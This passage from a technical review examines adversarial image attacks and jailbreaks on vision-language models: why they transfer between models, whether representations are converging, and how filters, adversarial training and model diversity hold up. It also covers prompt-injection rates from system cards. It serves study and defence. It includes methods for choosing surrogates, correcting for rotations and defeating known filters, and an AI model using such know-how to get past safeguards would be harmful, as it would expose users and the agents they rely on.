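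This could also explain why adding surrogates helps encoder attacks but usually doesn't help end-to-end jailbreaks. In Dong and colleagues' small test on 20 images, attacks on Bard succeeded at most once with one encoder, two or three times with two, and four times with all three. To match another picture on several encoders, an attack must get hundreds of numbers right on each, and features that really belong to that picture can satisfy all the encoders at once. A jailbreak only has to make certain words likely, which may be why the extra models in Schaeffer and colleagues' ensembles constrained the image so little.

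By contrast, Niu and colleagues claim in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) that more surrogates generally make image jailbreaks more transferable. But Schaeffer and colleagues' objections to their way of counting successes apply to this claim too.

### What the projector can and can't explain

The projector seems to matter for image jailbreaks. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, an extra stage of projector training was enough to block transfer, which fits Gupta and colleagues' measurements of the vectors after the projector. A projector learns to handle ordinary photographs during training, but its response to unusual encoder outputs may still depend on its initial weights and how it was trained.

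But many attacks work with projectors they weren't built for. Encoder attacks do so on closed systems, and Cui and colleagues' images did so on open models. Changing the projector therefore seems to block perturbations that depend on quirks of the original one, but not recognisable content, which the model needs in order to describe pictures.

Image jailbreaks can also fail to transfer between models that have no projector. Rando and colleagues' jailbreaks didn't transfer between the two sizes of Chameleon. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two versions represent images too differently for the attacks to transfer, but they didn't test any early-fusion models like Chameleon. The larger Chameleon also refuses often, which makes the failure hard to interpret.

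### An experiment that varies only the objective

The existing comparisons change several things at once. Encoder attacks usually aim for visible content, often with random crops, while end-to-end jailbreaks aim for particular text and often let the optimiser change the whole image freely. A better experiment would keep the surrogates, starting photographs, perturbation budget, crops and optimisation method the same. It would then vary the goal separately from the place where the attack measures its progress:

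| Goal | Progress measured at the encoder | Progress measured in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Content of another photograph | Match that photograph's encoder output | Make a caption of that photograph more likely |
| A fixed sentence unrelated to either photograph | Match an encoder output that makes the surrogate write the sentence | Make the sentence more likely |

The sentence should be harmless, such as "The library closes at nine", so that differences in safety training don't affect the result. For the lower left cell, researchers would find an image that makes the surrogate write the sentence, then record the encoder's output for that image and optimise other photographs to match it.

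The targets should include models that share the surrogate's encoder and language model but have separately trained projectors, and models with different encoders. Researchers should compare attacks that succeed equally often on the surrogate, because a weak attack has little effect to transfer. They also need to check how often unaltered photographs pass the test for each goal.

If the attack's goal determines transfer, only the two attacks in the upper row should work on other models. If optimising through the whole model prevents transfer, only the two in the left column should work. If geometric alignment is the explanation, the sentence attacks should work better on targets whose projector outputs point in nearly the same directions as the surrogate's, while attacks that convey the content of a photograph should depend much less on this alignment.

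Repeating the experiment without crops would test whether end-to-end attacks fail to transfer because the optimiser has too much freedom. If so, the attack that makes a caption more likely should transfer well with crops and poorly without them, even though its goal is the same.

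## Does transfer grow as models become more alike?

Attacks tend to transfer better between closely related models. If all large models are becoming more alike, transfer should get easier over time, and one attack might eventually work on every model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on the same way of representing the world, whatever data they learn from. Photographs and captions record the same world, so a model that learns well from either should discover the same relations between things.

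Huh and colleagues expect models to become more alike for several reasons. The more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are better at finding the best of these, and training also favours simple solutions, probably more strongly in larger models. They compared 78 vision models by measuring how often pairs agreed on a photograph's nearest neighbours. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. But this agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

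*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) argues that if representations converge, adversarial examples should transfer more. In the original version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues suggested that convergence might even allow one-size-fits-all attacks on models' internal vectors. For that to happen, models' representations would have to match in the details that attacks exploit and use the same internal directions. The convergence hypothesis itself is weaker. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states it as convergence to one representation "up to some transform", which could be a rotation, so the internal directions could still differ between models.

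### How much do models agree?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison between images and text on far more data. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest in a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The average overlap was 0.135, but it fell to 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead.

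With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest make up about 1% of the collection, so two models' nearest neighbours can overlap just because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, both models can find sensible matches that differ. A vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items at every collection size, the overlap stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

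Short captions explain only part of this difference. On a set of labelled photographs, agreement between vision and language models rose as captions lengthened to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. This agreement, measured by comparing the distances between all pairs of items, was still 51% to 58% of that between two vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models still agree more with vision models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 items. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off among recent models. The earlier trend partly continued when they measured strength by text prediction or common-sense completion.

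Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a problem with the measurements themselves. Some similarity scores, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), rise with the length of a model's vectors even when two models have nothing in common. For n inputs and random vectors of d numbers, the uncorrected CKA score is about

d / (d + n)

With 1,000 inputs and vectors of 1,000 numbers, two unrelated models would have a similarity score of about 0.5. Larger models usually have longer vectors, which alone can make them look more alike. They also have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers.

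Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling which inputs belonged together. Most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared, but the agreement on nearest neighbours persisted. Koepke and colleagues point out, however, that these neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the data, so the remaining agreement may be just as coarse.

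The same bias may affect the CKA scores of up to 0.99 that Gupta and colleagues found between independently developed language models. They used 100 text passages, and with so few, random vectors of 4,096 numbers would score about 0.98. Real models' vectors aren't random, so their scores are probably less biased.

An attack built on one image encoder usually has to fool another image encoder, so weak agreement between images and text matters less for image attacks than agreement between image encoders. Koepke and colleagues found much stronger agreement between models of the same kind. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

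But even this agreement doesn't guarantee transfer. One of the pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, yet DINOv2 was the weakest surrogate when Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA, which uses CLIP. And all these comparisons use ordinary photographs and text, not perturbed images.

### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closer to what an attacker needs. They compared how changes to a model's internal vectors affect its output. For each word t, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

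v_t = Jᵀu_t

Here u_t is the vector the model's output layer uses to score the word, and J describes how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final layer, on average, across many texts.

Murphy and Brostow calculated these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families and compared them using a version of CKA that corrects for the bias from vector length. Between models from different families, the average similarity rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The output layers' word vectors alone scored 0.64, so the earlier layers add to the agreement. Similarity grew with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off, though the models ranged up to 32 billion.

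CKA ignores rotation, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that the models use the same directions. A vector taken from one model and inserted unchanged into another will usually have little effect, as Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts showed. But if the two models differ only by a rotation, an attacker who knows the rotation can correct for it. In Gupta and colleagues' notation, the second network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its output weights are Qᵀw. If the attacker inserts Q⁻¹r instead of r, the second network's output shifts by

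(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹r) = wᵀQQ⁻¹r = w · r

which is the shift that r causes in the first network. In the earlier example with two numbers, adding (0.5, 0) had no effect on the second network's output. The rotated vector is (0, 0.5), and adding that raises the output by 0.5.

To estimate the rotation, a researcher needs matching vectors from both models. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for the same word, the best rotation R minimises

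Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation R on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They inserted each rotated vector into the second language model and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. At middle depth, these changes correlated at 0.78 with those caused by the second model's own vector. The best linear map of any kind reached 0.85, so a rotation captured most of what a linear map could.

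The method even worked between a language model and a vision-language model. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained without images, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal vectors for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant. In tests with several language models and pairs of objects, adding such vectors to one half of a picture made the vision-language model report the new object only in that half 92% of the time.

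This shows that a representation attack could cross between independently trained models. But the attacker would need the target's internal vectors to fit the rotation and a way to insert the result into the model. The closed systems that attackers want to reach provide neither, and an attacker with that much access could usually attack the target directly. The rotation might still save work for someone who wants to reuse one attack on many open models. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024) proposes a similar approach for defenders, who do have access to their own models. It fits a linear map on harmless inputs and uses it to carry a direction typical of attacks from one vision-language model to another, where the direction helps detect adversarial inputs.

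An attacker who changes pixels may not need to know the rotation. Most encoder attacks try to reduce the angle between the perturbed image's vector and the target's vector, and rotating both vectors doesn't change that angle. If two encoders differed only by a rotation on every possible image, an attack built on one would work equally well on the other. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that independently trained CLIP-style models differ by little more than a rotation on photographs of pets. A rotation fitted on images also aligned the models' text vectors. But many attacks fail to transfer between CLIP encoders, which suggests that this relationship breaks down on perturbed images.

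Murphy and Brostow's result doesn't extend to these encoders either. DINOv2's output-sensitive directions agreed with those of language models less well than a baseline with randomised layers did. For CLIP and SigLIP 2, the agreement disappeared once Murphy and Brostow removed what the accompanying text encoder could explain. They suggest that a model's directions align in this way only if it learns to produce words or categories directly, which the encoders that attackers most often use as surrogates don't do.

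### Two attacks across model generations

A more direct test is to run the same attack on successive models. Jia and colleagues ran two rival attacks, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack, on 11 closed models, with the same 1,000 image pairs, five surrogates and success threshold. These attacks give a fairer comparison between generations than the team's own attack, because the team chose some of its settings based on its results on the earlier models.

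| Target model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% |

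Attack success followed no common trend across the model families. It rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then fell well below the GPT-5.4 rate on all three GPT-5.6 models. It rose and then fell on Claude, and rose slightly on Gemini. With 1,000 pairs, chance could explain differences of up to about 4 points, which includes most of the differences between successive Gemini models but not the drop on GPT-5.6. The two attacks had nearly identical success rates on every GPT model, so the drop probably reflects a change in the models rather than a weakness in one attack.

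The original M-Attack worked much less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but it worked more often on a newer Claude model than on an older one. Its success rate was 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its developers' test and 42.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Jia and colleagues' test. The later test used five surrogates instead of three, which may explain part of the increase.

Larger models aren't consistently easier to attack either, although the convergence hypothesis predicts they are more alike. M-Attack-v2 succeeded about 81% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 and 64.8% on the 78-billion-parameter version. Its success rate was 70.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 69.3% on the 72-billion-parameter version.

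These figures are weak evidence against convergence, because the models differ in other ways. The table compares models from different product tiers, with a Flash-Lite model against later Flash models and a Sonnet against later Opus models. A company may also change how its software resizes images, or add undisclosed safeguards. GPT-5.6 could be harder to fool for any of these reasons, even if its representations had become more like those of other models.

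Another problem is that the surrogates stay the same while the targets change, and two of the five are CLIP encoders from 2021. If new closed models were becoming more like one another but less like those old encoders, attacks built on CLIP would transfer less even as attacks between the new models transferred more. Researchers could detect this only with attacks built on current models, and outsiders can't build those on closed models.

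### Convergence or shared parts?

Models can also become more alike because their developers use the same parts. Huh and colleagues note that many systems build on a small number of pretrained models, but that this doesn't show that different pretrained models will arrive at the same representation. Two vision-language models with the same encoder may share a weakness because they contain nearly the same network. Shared training data can have a similar effect, as can training one model on another's answers.

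The evidence that shared parts and training cause transfer is much stronger than the evidence that convergence does. Malik and colleagues changed only LLaVA's encoder, and Angell and colleagues trained surrogates on their targets' answers. In both experiments, transfer changed with how much the models had in common. No study has similarly shown that transfer rises as models converge without sharing encoders, data or outputs.

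Transfer also depends on how encoders are trained. Li and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on small CIFAR-10 images transferred poorly between encoders trained with different objectives. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained classifiers rely on similar, more general features, and that attacks transfer well between them. If many developers trained their encoders to resist attacks in the same way, the encoders might share more of their remaining weaknesses.

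Correlations between similarity and transfer are harder to interpret, because closely related models are usually similar too. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) analyzed pairs of language models from the same family separately from pairs in different families. Within families, text attacks transferred much better between models with higher CKA, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs had slightly less transfer. If similarity alone drove transfer, the correlation should be positive in both groups. The negative correlation doesn't show that similarity protects a model, since some models may be easy to jailbreak from any surrogate. Among image classifiers, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also found that complex networks such as DenseNet were less similar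 to the others but more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

Wertheizer and colleagues also changed similarity directly. They trained models to represent harmful requests differently from how a second, fixed model represents them. The success rate of transferred attacks fell to 1.1% or less on all five models they tested, including Mistral-7B, where it had been 36%. But the training also pushed the models towards refusing harmful requests, which would reduce success regardless of similarity. Training only to reduce similarity also brought the rate close to zero, but training strong enough to do this damaged the models' answers to harmless prompts. A damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer because it can't answer well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

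If transfer depends mainly on shared parts, attacks built on public encoders should become less effective as more developers train their own, even if the models keep improving. If it depends on convergence instead, those attacks should keep working, because the new encoders would learn much the same representations.

Researchers could test this fairly with open models. They could collect several from each year that don't share encoders or training data and weren't trained on one another's outputs, build attacks on each, and try them on the others from the same year. A rise in transfer from year to year would be the first good evidence that convergence itself makes attacks transfer. Finding enough such models would be hard, since most developers train on much the same internet data.

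## Does low transfer make a system secure?

If attacks built on open models rarely work on a company's closed model, the company has a reasonable case for counting that as protection. Transfer is the cheapest way to attack a closed model with altered images, because the attacker does all the work on downloaded models and the company sees nothing until the finished image arrives. Stealing the weights or sending many queries costs money and can give the attacker away. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, argue that most research wrongly assumes an attacker with white-box access, and that a practical defence should concentrate on attackers who use public models.

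*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests that modular systems may get some of this protection without added defenses. It describes the mismatch between models' internal interfaces as "a natural defense against transfer attacks".

But the mismatch only stops attacks that depend on a model's internal directions, and a change to the pixels can transfer even when those directions differ between models. Gupta and colleagues also found that perturbations inserted at the first layer of image classifiers transferred better than those inserted at later layers, though still poorly. So the protection may be weaker close to the input, the only place an outside attacker can reach.

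### A low rate can mean a weak attack

In Jia and colleagues' comparison on six closed models, Chain of Attack succeeded 0.1% of the time on average and AnyAttack 0.6%, while their new attack succeeded 75.0% of the time. All three attacks used the same image pairs, surrogates, perturbation budget and number of optimisation steps. Testing with only the two older methods would have made the six models look almost immune.

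Chain of Attack failed on all 1,000 pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate against that model is below about 0.3%. But the newest attack succeeded on 74.4% of the same pairs, so Chain of Attack's failure is little evidence that Claude is secure. Testing Chain of Attack on more images would not have shown that Claude was vulnerable.

A control on open models would have revealed the problem, because Chain of Attack also averaged only 0.2% on six of them, where the newest attack reached 86.3%. An attack that fails everywhere can't show that one model is safer than another. M-Attack is more informative, with averages of 59.2% on the open models and 34.8% on the closed ones. But that gap of 24 percentage points shrinks to 11 with the newest attack, so much of the closed models' apparent resistance was specific to M-Attack. A better attack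 may raise the closed models' average above the newest attack's 75%.

### What repeated attempts add

Even a low success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of success and 100 attempts give 99.4%.

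Real attempts usually aren't independent. The best measurements come from prompt injections against AI agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a similar computer-use test. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

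| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) | 66% |

The formula overestimates success because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the Opus 5 test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

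If pᵢ is the success rate in scenario i and p̄ is the average over all scenarios, then

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The two sides are equal only when every scenario is equally vulnerable or n is 1. If the average is 5% because every scenario has a 5% rate, 20 attempts break 64% of scenarios. If it is 5% because one scenario in 20 always breaks and the rest never do, 20 attempts still break only 5%.

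Repeated attempts with altered pictures are not independent for another reason. If an attacker resends the same file, the vision encoder normally produces the same vectors, so only the randomness in the model's choice of words can change the result. To get a fresh chance, the attacker has to change the photograph, the intended image or the surrogates. Even then, every attempt may fail for the same reason, such as the company's software shrinking every picture and removing the perturbation.

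However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. One successful attack can also cause a lot of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Attackers who don't need transfer

Low transfer gives no protection to a model with public weights, because an attacker can optimise directly on it. The end-to-end image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested hardly transferred, but they broke every model they were optimised against.

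A system that resists transfer attacks may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can query it and use its answers. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested both kinds of attack on an adversarially trained image classifier. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, none of ten transfer attacks fooled it more than 2.9% of the time. The Square attack, which uses no surrogate and refines the image according to the target's responses, succeeded 16% of the time. Measuring only transfer would therefore have missed most of this classifier's weakness. The advantage of querying may be smaller on closed vision-language models, because a chatbot's text gives an attacker less information than a classifier's scores do.

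Attackers may also find or make a better surrogate. Image jailbreaks did transfer between closely related models, and Angell and colleagues made text surrogates more like their targets by training them on the targets' harmless answers. A company that releases an open model with the same encoder as its closed one gives attackers a closely related model to develop attacks on.

### Filtering the picture

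A company can process every image before it reaches the model, without retraining the model. Jia and colleagues tested six such filters on adversarial images from their own attack and from M-Attack-v2. Each figure is an average over six closed models, with 100 image pairs per model.

| Filter | What it does | M-Attack-v2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | Discards mostly fine detail | 55.7% | 80.3% |
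| Bit-depth reduction | Leaves 16 levels per colour | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Smooths the picture but keeps strong edges | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with a neural network | 37.0% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | Replaces each value with the middle one of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | Rebuilds the picture with a neural network | 29.7% | 58.7% |

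Every filter helped, but none stopped either attack. DISCO, the best filter, cut M-Attack-v2's success rate by more than half, but the newer attack's by less than a third. Against DISCO, the newer attack still worked almost as often as M-Attack-v2 did with no filter. A company that installed DISCO would therefore lose most of the benefit if attackers switched to the newer attack.

Reducing the number of colour levels does so little because the average change over a patch of many pixels is about the same after rounding as before. Sixteen levels across a range of 0 to 255 are 17 apart. If the attacker raises a colour value by 16, rounding moves it to the next level about 94% of the time. If the attacker raises it by 8, rounding moves it up only about 47% of the time, but each move is a full 17, so the average increase is still about 8.

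The attacks in this comparison weren't designed to get past the filters. Djilani and colleagues describe earlier work in which preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know about it, but attacks designed around the preprocessing easily overcame it. A filter's strength therefore depends partly on keeping it secret. The comparison also measures only attack success, not how much the filters harm ordinary use, such as reading small print.

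Random noise is harder to plan for, because the attacker can't know the exact values in advance. Malik and colleagues found that noise protected LLaVA even against an attacker who knew the system would add it and optimised the picture over many noisy copies. The noise only slightly reduced performance on clean pictures.

Measurements by Malik and colleagues suggest that noise works as a defence because adversarial pictures seem to occupy unstable positions among the encoder's vectors. Noise moves them much further than it moves ordinary pictures, and mostly back towards the original. As the noise increased, the cosine between the vectors for an attacked picture and its clean version rose from 0.53 to 0.71. But Malik and colleagues say that noise does not protect against attackers with full white-box access who adapt to the defence, and they recommend it only as a black-box defence.

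### Training the encoder to resist

Adversarial training is meant to remove the model's weaknesses, which filters leave in place. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) describes such training as effective but resource-intensive, and warns that it may not work against every kind of attack.

Malik and colleagues compared several hardened encoders in LLaVA-1.5. FARE's vectors stay close to those of the original CLIP, so developers can swap it into an existing model. AdvXLCLIP-L is about the same size as CLIP, but its developers trained it on captioned images at large scale and attacked the images throughout. Its vectors don't have to match CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues trained a new projector and adapted the language model to it. The table gives average scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The attacks are white-box,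 with a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the whole system | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

On clean pictures, AdvXLCLIP-L lowers caption quality by 4 points and accuracy by about 3 points, but it retains much more of its performance under attack than FARE does. Accuracy fell by more than the average on questions about words in pictures, from 42.9% with CLIP to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. That could matter for an agent that reads documents or screenshots.

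The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strongest attack was still zero. The same training helped when they started from a hardened encoder. They conclude that a language model can't learn to compensate for fragile visual features.

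White-box attacks are a harder test than transfer, so a hardened encoder should do better against attacks from other models. Djilani and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks they tried, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 90% of the time and an adversarially trained one 2.9% of the time. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that its hardened encoder gave better protection against attacks transferred between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with a budget of 4/255. But most attacks on closed models use a budget of 16/255, which is twice the largest in Malik and colleagues' table and four times that in the other two tests.

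Attackers can also use hardened models as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary surrogates with hardened ones, the GHOST attack's success rate against one of the most robust classifiers rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The rate for BASES, which combines surrogates with queries, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. These rates are still low, and against an ordinary classifier, hardened surrogates did worse than ordinary ones by 35 percentage points on average. An attacker who doesn't know whether a closed model is hardened would have to try both kinds of surrogate.

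In 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues tried a more specialised kind of training called PubDef, which trains a classifier against attacks from public models and uses game theory to choose which attacks to prepare for. They tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack methods. Under the strongest of these attacks, it classified 62% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and it lost almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

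The defence works well against the attacker it was designed for, but it depends on future surrogates and attacks resembling those used in its training. Later work by Djilani and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues focuses instead on general adversarial training, which reduces accuracy more but also protects against attackers who have the weights.

### Does deliberate diversity help?

A company could also make its model unlike the public ones, or use several different models together. The benefit of several models depends on how the system combines their answers. Suppose an attack makes each of two models misread 20% of pictures in the way the attacker wants. If the system acts only when both models agree, the attack succeeds 4% of the time when their errors are independent, and 10% of the time when half the pictures that fool one model also fool the other. If the system acts on either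 model's answer, the attack succeeds 36% of the time with independent errors, compared with 20% for a single model.

Djilani and colleagues found an example of model diversity weakening a defence against transfer attacks. The defence blends the outputs of an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for white-box robustness, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older classifiers with simple adversarial training. The researchers suspect that attacks built on ordinary surrogates succeeded by fooling the ordinary classifier in the blend.

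Security also depends on how the models differ. A separately trained projector can block end-to-end jailbreaks, but encoder attacks work even with projectors that weren't used to create them. A company worried about encoder attacks would need an encoder that responds to different patterns, and attackers already prepare for some variety by combining surrogates. Jia and colleagues used five surrogates that were trained in several different ways. Their attack succeeded on more than 55% of image pairs on each of 11 closed models from three companies, so the differences between those models evidently weren't enough to stop it.

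Defences that check different things may be more useful than several models that do the same job. Anthropic's products can combine probes, which look for hidden instructions in incoming material, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios with neither safeguard and in none with both. But those attacks used readable instructions, and a probe that looks for instructions may miss a picture that only makes a model mistake one product for another. Limits on the agent's actions could still reduce the damage.

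### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include detailed tests of prompt injection, but neither lists a section on invisibly altered images. The closest tests use screenshots containing hostile content that the model can read.

The cards do contain useful evidence about transfer. Gray Swan took attacks from its public competitions that had worked on several models and tried them on new ones. In the September card, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.0% within 15 attempts. Its rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding, and 0.0% for other software tools. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%.

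These rates depend heavily on the set of attacks used. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, with 1,130 attacks, and 4.8% in September, with 1,804 attacks and nine more scenarios. The rate rose even though the September test also switched on some general safeguards. Anthropic says models attacked in the competitions usually do worse, because people tailored attacks to them, and the card leaves those models out. The published rates therefore cover only attackers who never practised on the model.

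Models that perform similarly against transferred attacks can perform differently on more demanding tests. In the July transfer test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5 and 2.6% on Mythos 5. In the browser test, which used attacks by professional testers and no additional safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded on Opus 5 and 29.7% on Mythos 5. The tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the transfer results didn't show such a large gap. According to both cards, fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

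### What to test before claiming robustness

A company can read its own model's weights, an advantage over outside researchers, so it should start with white-box attacks on the complete system, including any resizing and filters. These show roughly how much damage an attack with a given budget can do. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence that uses added text, found that models kept more of their accuracy under transfer and query attacks than under a strong white-box attack. If a transferred attack does better than the white-box one, the white-box test is probably flawed, for example because the defence hides useful gradients without removing the weakness.

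Transfer tests should use the strongest recent attacks and the surrogates a well-informed attacker would choose. Those surrogates include the public encoder that the company's own encoder started from, any open models the company has released, and both robust and ordinary encoders. Testers should also run each attack on an open model that it is known to fool. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the company's model is not evidence of robustness.

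The company also needs to test attackers who can send queries and who know about its filters. When attackers can make repeated attempts, it should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and how many scenarios the attacker eventually broke. In the Opus 5 tests, the share of successful attempts was nearly the same in computer use (0.54%) and coding (0.56%), but attackers broke 1 of 14 scenarios in computer use and 13 of 40 in coding.
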